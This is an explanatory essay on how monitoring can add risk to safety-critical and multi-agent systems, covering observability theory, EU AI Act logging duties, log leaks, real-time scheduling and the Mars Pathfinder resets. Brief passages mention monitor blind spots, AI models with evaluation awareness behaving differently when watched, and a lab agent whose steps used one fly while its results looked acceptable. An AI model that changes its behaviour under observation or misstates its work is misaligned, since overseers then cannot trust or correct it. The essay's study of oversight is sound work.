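# When Observation Is Not Neutral: Monitoring Safety-Critical Multi-Agent Systems

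## What a neutral observer would be, and why safety-critical systems must be watched

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or cause serious physical or social damage. Common examples are flight computers, chemical-plant controllers and driverless cars. An electricity grid also counts, because outages harm people. Many of these are also multi-agent systems, in which several programs, machines or AI models each choose actions and affect one another. Engineers monitor these systems as they run by collecting and checking telemetry, the measurements, logs and traces that a system sends to its observers.

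Measuring a system can change it. Physicists call this the observer effect, and software engineers use the term "probe effect" when the code or equipment that measures a program alters the program's behaviour. Microsoft's *The Observer Effect*, a position paper for developers, lists reliability and performance problems among the main risks of telemetry. A shopping website can usually tolerate a small slowdown, but the same delay may cause a flight computer with a deadline every few milliseconds to miss one.

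### Why these systems need watching

Testing cannot show that a flight computer is safe enough to run without a monitor. In *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems*, a survey for NASA, Goodloe and Pike (2010) give the target for flight-critical electronics as a chance of catastrophic failure no greater than one in a billion per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far too long to test. Mathematically proving the code correct was impractical for industrial designs when they wrote. The remaining option they describe is a monitor that compares the system's behaviour with a specification and, if they differ, returns the system to a known good state. They left open whether such monitors make these systems more reliable.

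One of their cases shows how a recorded fault can still endanger a flight when the record reaches neither the pilots nor the flight software. On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing out of Perth when its display indicated that it was close to its overspeed limit and close to stalling at the same time. The nose pitched up and the indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots before the pilots brought the aircraft back to Perth. Nobody was injured. The upset originated with an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier, in June 2001, and kept putting out high readings. A maintenance computer logged the failure, but the crew could not read that log directly, and the navigation unit did not check it at start-up. When another accelerometer failed, a software bug let the old one's readings back into the calculation.

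The same argument applies to AI. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that developers run most pre-release tests in controlled settings, and that a model can respond differently to the same input at different times. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

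### Two meanings of observability

In control theory, observability is a yes-or-no property. Rudolf Kálmán introduced it around 1960 for linear systems, whose next state is a fixed linear function of the present one. If x is the hidden state, a list of n numbers, and y is the sensor's output, then x(t+1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t). The system is observable if an outsider who knows A and C can recover the state from the outputs. This is possible exactly when the matrix formed by vertically stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

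The state of a cart rolling along a track at constant speed consists of its position and velocity. A position sensor makes the cart observable, because the difference between two successive readings gives the velocity. A speedometer does not, because it gives the same reading wherever the cart started. Reading it more often would not help, so finding the position requires a different sensor.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) extends this to AI monitors that watch a trading or lending agent for violations. Some violations are visible immediately. Others stay hidden from the monitors but affect the controlled state after a lag. Adding monitors, sampling more often or reducing noise yields no information about the rest. The proof uses a linear model with two or three dimensions, which the paper calls a caricature of real agent telemetry, so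 it shows that such blind spots can exist but not how common they are.

Software engineers use "observability" more loosely, as a matter of degree and often of tooling. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) applies the term to products that capture logs, traces and metrics from agents for debugging and later analysis. Burgess (2019), in *From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems*, distinguishes observability, the ability to see a system, from monitoring, which is following what can be seen, and adds that seeing is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. The stricter and looser usages both concern how far an outsider can infer a system's internal state from what it emits.

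Multi-agent systems make that harder, because a fault can lie solely in how the parts interact. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore recommends monitoring not only uptime and latency but also which agent delegated what to which, and signs that an agent is drifting from its role. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from customer support. General-support agents escalate 13 per cent of issues to technical specialists, against a baseline of 12 per cent, which is well within normal variation. The specialists pass some of these to account management, which finds a technical problem and sends them back. Each issue now takes five handovers where one or two should do, but none of the three departments' monitors flags anything. Detecting the problem would require comparing all three sets of records, so the natural remedy is to collect more telemetry and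 combine it in one place.

### The paradox as an argument

More telemetry has costs of its own, and from there the argument runs as follows.

1. Operators can correct a fault in a running system only if some sign of it reaches them.
2. Testing and proof leave faults in safety-critical systems, so somebody must observe those systems while they run.
3. Every observer uses a resource, adds a component or supplies information to someone.
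4. A lost resource, an extra component or a new piece of information can each cause a failure.
5. So the observation that safety requires can itself make the system less safe.

The second premise is too broad. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) considers an action that is safe in one state and dangerous in another, and a checker that must tell the states apart from its observations. Suppose the checker permits the action with probability at least 1 − β in the safe state and at most α in the dangerous one. If δ is the most by which any observation can separate the two states, then 1 − β − α cannot exceed δ. When the states look identical, δ is zero, and a checker that almost never permits the action in the dangerous state will almost never permit it in the safe state either. But the paper also gives two ways to stay safe without better observation: designers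 can prove in advance that the dangerous state never arises, or they can allow only actions that are safe in both states. Observation is then needed only for the risks that these methods do not rule out.

Even with that correction, the conclusion is a trade-off, not a contradiction. It would be a contradiction only if every possible observer added at least as much harm as it prevented, which the premises don't imply. Let H(o) be the expected harm from faults that an observer o fails to reveal in time, A(o) the expected harm that o adds, and H(0) the expected harm with no observer. Observation is worth having whenever A(o) is smaller than H(0) − H(o), and the designer's task is to minimize H(o) + A(o). Sometimes that means using fewer monitors, because if a fault lies in a blind spot, adding monitors of the same kind raises A(o) without lowering H(o). *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification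 from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes the trade-off in engineering terms, saying that any observing mechanism should intrude as little as possible while still providing enough information for its purpose.

People can rarely calculate H and A with confidence, so the choice becomes a judgement. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the test-ban talks of 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical expert. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections offered assurance but also opportunities for espionage. The treaty that year did not cover underground tests.

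### A test for neutrality

There would be no paradox if an observer could add nothing to the system it watches. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) provides notation for defining such an observer. It describes a system by a probability distribution d over paths, which are sequences of states. A separate mapping turns each path into the signals the monitor receives, and the monitor estimates risk from them. The monitor does not appear in d, so the definition assumes that it is neutral.

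Let d(o) be the distribution over the system's paths with observer o attached, and d(0) the distribution without it. The observer is neutral if d(o) = d(0), meaning that attaching it does not change the probability of any path. Its departure from neutrality is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. The definition compares distributions because two runs of the same system differ even without an observer, through chance and changes in its surroundings. Whether an observer looks neutral also depends on what a path includes. For example, an observer that delays every action by a tenth of a second looks neutral if paths leave out time.

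An observer can be neutral in this sense, leaving every probability unchanged, and still cause harm, for example by producing a log that a thief later steals. A monitor should also stop being neutral once it has found a danger. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) says that data should reach the monitor without disturbing the system, and that the monitor should influence normal operation only when it detects a safety violation. Observers that make changes at other times can cause problems. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that an audit program in a working AI-agent system also applied fixes, and caused three incidents before its operators adopted the rule "audit observes, never mutates".

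It is hard to test whether an observer is neutral, because learning how a system behaves unobserved requires recording its behaviour. In the 2007 workshop paper *Understanding Measurement Perturbation in Trace-based Data*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues acknowledged that no one can collect data without perturbation, so they compared two observers instead. Their baseline used counters built into the processor, which they read only every 10 to 200 milliseconds. They then added software counters to the programs and looked for changes in how the hardware measurements varied together.

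In a chess program, the correlation between misses in two levels of the processor's fast memory fell from 0.8 to below 0.5 when added code raised the number of instructions by about 2.25 per cent. A compression program barely changed at 2.5 per cent. In a processor simulator, an increase of 0.2 per cent cut the match between one signal and its baseline from above 0.9 to 0.3, but the match recovered as the researchers added more counters. Low overhead is therefore weak evidence of neutrality. However, the experiment measured statistical relations in four benchmark programs and gives little evidence of how often such shifts lead to failures.

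If a system behaves differently under two observers, at least one of them is not neutral, but matching behaviour does not show that both are neutral, because both may have shifted the system by the same amount. The comparison can also mislead when something else changes along with the observer. Diwan and co-authors later separated the observer effect, in which data collection perturbs the system, from measurement bias, in which the test environment favours some configurations over others. The same limit applies to experiments on AI agents. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) recorded and measured even the sessions in which they had told the agents that nobody was monitoring them.

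Removing the observer before the system goes into service can also change how the system behaves. According to the 2018 runtime-verification survey, removing probes from real-time software can change which data sits in fast memory, and so disrupt a schedule that worked with the probes in place.

### How watching adds risk

Observation can add risk by five routes.

- Timing and load: the observer takes processor time, memory or bandwidth that the system needs to meet its deadlines.
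- Shared failure: the observer and the system depend on the same network, software or power supply, so that one fault can disable both.
- Exposed records: the stored telemetry describes the system to anyone who steals it or reads it for another purpose.
- Waiting for a check: a system that may not act until a check is complete stands still when the check is slow or the checker is absent.
- Adaptation: an agent that recognises observation may behave differently under it, as AI models with evaluation awareness (the recognition that they are probably in a test) sometimes do.

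Fixing one way that monitoring affects a system can create another. *Thread Homeostasis* (2019) describes a detector of abnormal behaviour that takes its data from the kernel, the core of the operating system. This avoids modifying the certified software it monitors, which might then need recertification, but the detector still has to run on the same small computer. AI models used as observers add their own errors and incentives. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that in multi-agent deployments, agents monitor other agents, often within the same training process, so observation becomes part of the system.

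How much risk an observer adds depends partly on whether it sends anything. A passive observer reads signals that the system already emits, while an active observer sends a query or test input and reads the response. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a standard for how AI agents report their condition. It allows both kinds of observation, since an observer can read a shared status stream without contacting any agent or question a suspect agent directly. Reading the stream doesn't interrupt the agent, but an agent's report on itself may leave out what the observer most needs to know.

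A query can trigger a failure. Goodloe and Pike recount that before the launch of Space Shuttle flight STS-124, a diode failed in a unit that passed sensor data to the four main computers. Two computers received bad data, and the voting system excluded them as faulty. When engineers then queried the unit's built-in test equipment, the query triggered the loss of a third computer, though the diode was the underlying fault. Network scans, another form of active observation, have caused a robot arm to move.

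Checks also differ in whether the system waits for them. A blocking check must finish before the system acts, so it can prevent a harmful action, but it also delays every harmless one. It uses computing power as well. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic that classifiers which screen a model's output in real time can raise the cost of running it by more than 20 per cent. Non-blocking checks let the system carry on. Some run alongside it and interrupt when they find a problem, while others review the record afterwards. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviews about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding-agent traffic, with the review arriving some 30 minutes later. This does not slow the agent down, but a warning can come after colleagues have merged the code.

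## The EU AI Act: duties to log, watch and keep records

The European Union's AI Act makes much of this monitoring a legal duty. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, and its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, and Annex III lists eight areas of use, including critical infrastructure, education and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, which Annex I covers. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, but the European Commission, in its published answers to questions about the Act, considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover them. A company that puts an agent to a high-risk use therefore has the same duties as it would for any other system.

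### Who owes each duty

The Act divides these duties between providers, who develop a system and market it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, the organisations that use it.

| Duty | Who owes it | How long, or how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | For the system's lifetime |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Provider; the deployer assigns the people | Whenever the system is in use |
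| Keep the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | At least six months |
| Monitor operation (Article 26) | Deployer | While using the system |
| Monitor after sale (Article 72) | Provider | For the system's lifetime |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider; the deployer must alert the provider | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

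*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer follow the system's operation. Only remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by face or other bodily features, have a minimum set of data to log: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the names of the people who verified it. For all other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit. Providers have to work that out from their risk assessment and the system's purpose.

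Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, and neither article sets a maximum.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must suspend use of a system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

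The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires a provider's monitoring after sale to include, where relevant, analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. Of these duties, this one comes closest to covering faults between agents, such as the customer-support cases that circled among three departments. The provider judges, at least at first, when this analysis is relevant.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

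Most of these duties do not bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 keep their wording but now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

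Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the logging duty, and the omnibus left that chapter at the Act's general starting date, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. For logging, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the two later dates. But Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. On paper, providers already have to report serious incidents, even though the rules that would make their systems high-risk do not yet apply. Most likely, the reporting duty has little practical effect until then, though a cautious provider might report anyway.

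Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years without the logs that Article 12 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

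These articles mostly don't apply to aircraft and industrial machinery, because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws. The omnibus moved machinery into this group. The Commission must now add matching requirements to machinery law, including ones on logging and incident reporting, to apply by August 2028. In aviation, rule-makers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

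The duties were postponed mainly because the technical standards were late. A harmonised standard sets out in detail how to meet a legal requirement, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025, and in July 2026 EU lawmakers were still describing the standards for high-risk systems as delayed. Guidance on incidents has also been late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft for comment on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Guidance on monitoring after sale, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first logging duties begin.

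### Whether the Act treats oversight as a source of risk

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system in a form that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness is enough, arguing that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. Automation bias can make an overseer miss a fault, so it raises H(o), the harm from missed faults, rather than A(o), the harm that the observer adds.

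Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. It does not require providers to estimate the harm that oversight itself might cause. Proportionality could cover that harm in principle, since a safeguard that does more damage than it prevents is hardly proportionate. But a literal reader could conclude that a more dangerous system always needs more monitoring, even when the extra monitors would slow it or share its weaknesses.

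Two provisions reflect the fact that intervening can cause problems. The "stop" button must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, which implies that some ways of stopping are unsafe. And a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers allowed exceptions to this blocking check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 26, by contrast, requires a deployer to suspend a risky system without specifying what should replace it, even though a hospital that switches off its triage software, for example, must still triage emergency patients.

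The European Commission's *Article 73* is the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing the observer effect. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The drafters saw that examining a system can change it, but they wanted to preserve evidence for the next investigator, and the rule does not help with a system that is still running.

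The Act defers to data protection law on stored records. That law lets organisations collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary. The omnibus's new Article 4a is an example of more detailed rules. It lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias in a system, but only if other data will not work and they apply privacy protections such as replacing names with codes. They must also restrict and document access, share the data with nobody else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The articles on logs contain no such list of conditions, although a log can hold the same kinds of data.

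### One customer, several agents

Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose AI agents verify new customers' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. Suppose a fourth agent coordinates them and a member of staff approves the result. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not routine compliance checks. Before applying these duties, the bank's lawyers must therefore decide whether it has one high-risk system or one high-risk agent among several ordinary ones. The Act has no specific rule for this question. Treating the whole group as one system is safer because an error by the identity agent can change the credit decision.

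Article 12 would then require a record detailed enough to trace how the group reached its decision. In practice the bank would want to know which model and version each agent called, what data it fetched, what it passed on, and who approved the outcome. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is insufficient where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and these do not appear in system logs. Recording them would mean logging what staff do, such as how long the approving employee had the file open, which would create another set of personal data.

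No single party holds the whole record. The bank has the application and the final decision. The company that runs the language model has records of each call, the credit bureau has a record of which files the agent requested, and a software vendor may host the messages between agents. Each party must keep only the logs under its own control, and a company that only supplies the model is not the provider of the bank's system. Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The bank may be the provider if it built the system and runs it under its own name. As a financial institution, it would keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

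Srikumar and Nguyen warn that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would make the costs of retention and processing impractical. They give no storage prices, but *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test that allows a rough estimate. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words.

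If the bank's agents write that much about each customer and the bank takes on 5,000 customers a day, the messages fill about 220 megabytes a day, or 40 gigabytes over six months. Logging each model call in full multiplies that volume by about 45, to 1.8 terabytes, because an agent typically resends the whole conversation to the model with every message. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for plain cloud storage, storing all of it costs less than 40 dollars a month. Scanned documents, backups and a searchable index would raise the bill many times over, but it would still be a small expense for a bank.

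Reading the logs is the expensive part. At 240 words a minute, reading one customer's messages takes half an hour, so reading everyone's would take more than 300 full-time staff. Software can do most of the sifting, but it uses computing power, and Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. People still have to judge what the software flags. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 per cent report burnout. They recommend monitoring most heavily where the stakes are highest. Partnership on AI would also take into account how easily someone can reverse an agent's action and how much freedom the agent has. By these criteria, a money transfer would get much closer monitoring than a meeting summary.

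### What a human overseer can do with the record

Complete records can reveal errors that a check of the result would miss. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across flies. The agent's final figures fell within the permitted tolerance, but when the researchers reviewed its steps, they found that it had used only one fly, whose speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

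Other errors can get past a careful reader of the log. The same laboratory's agents sometimes passed data between two programming languages, one counting from zero and the other from one. This shifted every label by one video frame, but the program ran without errors and the graph still looked plausible. The lead researcher relied on a few simple checks chosen for the task. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot in which they don't means something has gone wrong. Passi and Singh conclude that agent builders should show overseers the few signals that matter while there is still time to act, rather than everything the agent does.

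They set four conditions for effective oversight: knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing enough of what it does, having real control over it, and being able to intervene in time. In the products they observed, builders mostly provided the ability to intervene, and sometimes control, through pause buttons and approval prompts. These tools help little if the user cannot tell when to use them. More reliable agents can make the problem worse, because people grow complacent when failures are rare. The fieldwork covers one laboratory and its test tasks, so it explains how oversight breaks down but not how often.

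Passi and Singh ask deployers to give overseers time, training, authority and expertise, and to arrange access to the relevant records and independent review after an incident. Without these, they argue, overseers mainly take the blame for failures that others caused. Articles 14 and 26 cover much of this, since they require that overseers be able to understand, monitor and override the system, but neither article mentions time.

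Despite these limits, the records are hard to replace. Because of the variability that Rao and colleagues describe in their NIST report, an investigator who reruns the bank's case a month later may get a different decision. The log may be the only evidence of how the agents reached the first one.

### When the records leak

That evidence is also valuable to thieves. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz contacted the company.

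In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse traffic on its website for developers. The stolen records included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats or passwords. The attacker did not breach OpenAI's own systems. Mixpanel held the data only to measure how people used the site, and OpenAI stopped using the company after the breach.

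Neither company kept these records because of the AI Act, and neither leak is known to have injured anyone. The bank's logs would be more sensitive than Mixpanel's because they would hold identity documents and credit histories, and a fraudster could use them to see which applications the compliance agent lets through.

The usual defences are to record less, redact details readers won't need, limit who can open the logs, and delete them early. Each gives up some evidence. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared log format with these choices built in from the start. They note that network security engineers record perhaps one packet in a thousand to reduce the volume of data. Sampling can reveal an unusual pattern across many customers, but it would probably miss a single customer who was wrongly refused. A bank would do better to keep a short record of every case, replace names with codes, store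 the key to those codes separately, and keep full transcripts only for flagged cases.

The Act also sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, so a bank that wants to discard its logs after one month would need a basis in other law. For some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, but the company must still protect the originals while the order lasts.

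## Flight software: tracing code that uses the time it measures

For the bank, the main burden of a log was reading it. On a flight computer, writing the log can already cause problems, because it takes processor time that other work may need. Flight software usually consists of several programs, called tasks, that share a processor and have deadlines. In a hard real-time system, a late result counts as a failure. Instrumentation, the code engineers add to record what a task is doing, makes that task take longer and can delay the others.

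Programmers had met this problem by the mid-1980s. *A debugger for concurrent programs* (Gait, 1985) described a tool for examining programs made up of several interacting processes. A main concern was that the probe effect would hide the timing errors a programmer was looking for. The effect did not interfere in Gait's own examples, which contained deliberately planted errors. A second paper, *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs* (Gait, 1986), was devoted to the effect.

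*Debugging Parallel Systems* (Huselius, 2002) explains how adding code to investigate a fault can make the fault disappear. Suppose two tasks control the same machine, and one occasionally sends its command before the other's has taken effect. An engineer adds recording code to find out why. The extra code may lengthen the gap between the commands just enough to prevent the fault, which may return when the engineer removes the code. Such probes can also cause new faults. Sometimes a probe hides one fault and causes another, and the engineer repairs the wrong one.

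Fischmeister and Lam (2009) remark in *On Time-Aware Instrumentation of Programs* that experienced developers know the trick of making a fault go away by inserting just one instruction that does nothing.

### How half a millisecond of logging misses a deadline

Engineers can calculate whether added code will make a task late. Take a processor that always runs the most urgent task that is ready. The longest time R that a lower-priority task can need, from becoming ready to finishing, satisfies

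R = C + ⌈R/T⌉ × C_high

Here C is the processor time the lower-priority task needs, C_high is the time the high-priority task needs on each run, and T is the interval between those runs. The brackets round up to a whole number, so ⌈R/T⌉ is the number of times the high-priority task can run before the lower-priority one finishes. Because R appears on both sides, engineers start with R = C and repeat the calculation until R stops changing.

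Suppose the high-priority task takes 2 ms every 5 ms, while the low-priority task needs 3 ms and has a deadline of 7 ms. The first pass gives 3 + 2 = 5 ms, and putting 5 back into the equation gives 5 again. The low-priority task finishes just as the high-priority task is due to run a second time. If logging adds 0.5 ms to the low-priority task, the first pass gives 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 ms. The high-priority task now runs again at 5 ms, before the low-priority task has finished. The next pass therefore gives 3.5 + 4 = 7.5 ms, and the low-priority task misses its deadline.

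The 0.5 ms of logging caused a 2.5 ms delay, but even one extra microsecond would have made the lower task miss its deadline, finishing at 7.001 ms. According to a column published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, logging a message to memory takes less than a microsecond, or longer if two processes try to log at once and the operating system has to step in. That time is negligible in most programs, but here a single message could cause a missed deadline.

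Average load would not reveal the danger either. If the lower task runs every 10 ms, the processor is still idle a quarter of the time with the logging in place. Where the logging runs matters more.

| Where the 0.5 ms of logging runs | Lower task finishes at | Meets the 7 ms deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| No logging | 5 ms | Yes |
| Inside the lower task | 7.5 ms | No |
| Inside the high-priority task | 8 ms | No |
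| In a separate task with the lowest priority | 5 ms | Yes; the logging itself finishes at 7.5 ms |

The last arrangement works only if the logging task never holds a resource that the other tasks need. The best-known software fault on Mars happened because a low-priority task held such a resource.

### The resets on Mars Pathfinder

NASA's Pathfinder landed on Mars on 4 July 1997. A few days into the mission, not long after it began gathering weather data, its computer started to reset itself. The story spread through *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997), a report of a conference talk by an executive of Wind River, the company that supplied the spacecraft's operating system, VxWorks. Eight days later, Glenn Reeves, who had led the flight software team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), corrected several points of the report in a first-hand account, *What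 really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997).

One processor controlled the whole spacecraft and exchanged data with the instruments over a shared bus, in cycles of an eighth of a second. In each cycle a distribution task passed on the data that had just arrived, and then a scheduling task set up the next exchange. The scheduling task also checked that the distribution task had finished. If it had not, the software reset the computer. A reset lost none of the data already collected, but it postponed the rest of the day's planned activities until the next day.

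The delay behind the resets came from a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. The low-priority weather task received its data through a message service that used such a lock. Sometimes medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it held the lock. The distribution task then needed the same lock to deliver new weather data, and had to wait. The weather task could not release the lock until the medium-priority tasks had finished with the processor, so they were in effect delaying a more urgent task, a problem engineers call priority inversion. If the distribution task was still unfinished when the scheduling task ran, the scheduling task declared an error.

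The check that set off the resets was itself a monitor, and its response turned a delay of a fraction of a second into a lost day. The team had accepted that tradeoff when they designed the computer to recover by resetting, and they had tested it through several resets in a row for the descent through the Martian atmosphere.

To find the cause, the engineers used a trace facility that one of them had built to track down a bug in an early version of VxWorks for this processor. Its ring buffers, areas of memory where new entries overwrite the oldest, recorded interrupts, messages and the use of locks. The full record was too large to send to Earth, so the team never saw a trace from Mars. They repeatedly ran the same activities in the laboratory and reproduced the reset in less than 18 hours. The scheduling task already contained code to stop the trace and output its contents when this error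 occurred, so they did not have to change the software first. Reeves agreed with Jones that the team could never have found the fault without such tools.

The repair switched on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it. The weather task could then finish with the lock before any medium-priority task ran. But Wind River had left this option off to save time, and the setting affected every lock of the same kind on the spacecraft. Like a probe, the repair could therefore shift the timing of unrelated tasks. Wind River's analysis predicted minimal slowdown, and JPL tested the change extensively before sending it up. *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Dr. Dobb's, 1999) adds that the spacecraft carried two copies of its software and that the team always left one original untouched in case a patch went wrong.

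### What "test what you fly" covered

According to Jones, the engineers had "fortuitously" left a debugging feature enabled and used it to make the repair. Reeves rejected both points, saying that the team made the repair through the spacecraft's normal patching process and had deliberately kept the debugging features in the software because they believed in the maxim "test what you fly and fly what you test". If they had removed the features after testing, they would have launched a program whose timing nobody had tested.

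It is less clear whether the trace was running on Mars. In 1997 Reeves wrote that the team did not use the debugging features on the flight spacecraft, but also that the trace started with the computer and ran until commanded to stop. Reeves's later article, in *Priority Inversion*, leaves out the maxim and contradicts itself, first describing the features as not enabled and then describing the trace facility as enabled in the flight software. This matters because if the trace was off on Mars, the laboratory was running a program with different timing. The fault appeared in both places, so the trace did not hide it, but the engineers could not have counted on that beforehand.

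The maxim also doesn't cover workload. The fault occurred only when weather data was coming in while medium-priority tasks were under heavy load. Before launch, the team had tested only up to the best data rates and scientific activity they expected, and conditions on Mars turned out better than that. They had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it, and they gave it a lower priority because they still had to finish the landing software. Reeves defended that choice because the spacecraft could survive a reset on the surface.

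### Leaving the probe in

Pathfinder's approach to instrumentation is the simplest design response to the probe effect. Engineers leave the recording code in permanently, count its running time as part of the task, and test and certify the system with it. This does not make the logging faster, but it shows engineers the effect on timing while they can still change the design. In the worked example, they would have calculated 7.5 ms before launch and could have cut the logging, moved it or chosen a faster processor.

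For this to work, the probe has to be running during the tests as well as present in the code. *Kernels and Tracing*, a Cambridge lecture (Watson, 2021), makes this point about DTrace, a tool that can switch probes on and off in a running operating system. Its probes have little effect until someone uses them, when the effect becomes very significant. They change how long tasks hold locks, for example, and what is in the processor's fast memory. A team that certifies a system with its probes off and switches them on in an emergency is therefore running a system it has not tested.

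Removing probes can be safe in two cases, which Huselius reports from earlier researchers. In both, the freed time must go only to the system's idle task, which runs when there is nothing else to do. The first case is a task that runs in a fixed time slot with idle time on either side. The second is a task with the lowest priority that never blocks the rest, like the separate logging task in the table. Removing the logging from inside the lower task would be riskier, because that task would then finish at 5 ms instead of 7.5 ms, and any commands it sends to a machine might arrive too soon.

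Permanent logs still have gaps, which depend on what the logger does when memory runs out. A ring buffer overwrites its oldest entries, so the origin of a slow-building fault may be gone by the time anyone looks. The logger described in *VxWorks Error Reporting*, a manual from the American physics laboratory Fermilab, instead discards new messages when its queue is full and counts how many it has skipped. A constantly repeating interrupt can fill the queue, so the log may have the least detail about the burst of activity that engineers most need to understand.

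Telemetry may also lack information that engineers later need. NASA (2013) recounts that minutes before Pathfinder entered the atmosphere, the team received a message suggesting that the spacecraft was running an old version of its software. Both the old and new versions were on board. The team had about ten minutes to decide whether to send a reboot command, but nobody had set up the spacecraft to report its software version, and there was no time to ask because a signal took eleven minutes to arrive.

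For systems with little time to spare, Fischmeister and Lam offer a tool that works out how long each path through a program can take and adds recording code only where the program will still meet its deadline. They tried it on the keyboard controller of the One Laptop per Child computer, whose main loop has to finish within 10 ms. They calculated that sending the trace over the serial connection could take up to 36 ms of every second, or 3.6 per cent of the processor's time. That is about a third of a millisecond per loop, not counting the recording itself. The slowest path may have no time left for recording, so the trace can be blank where a missed deadline is most likely.

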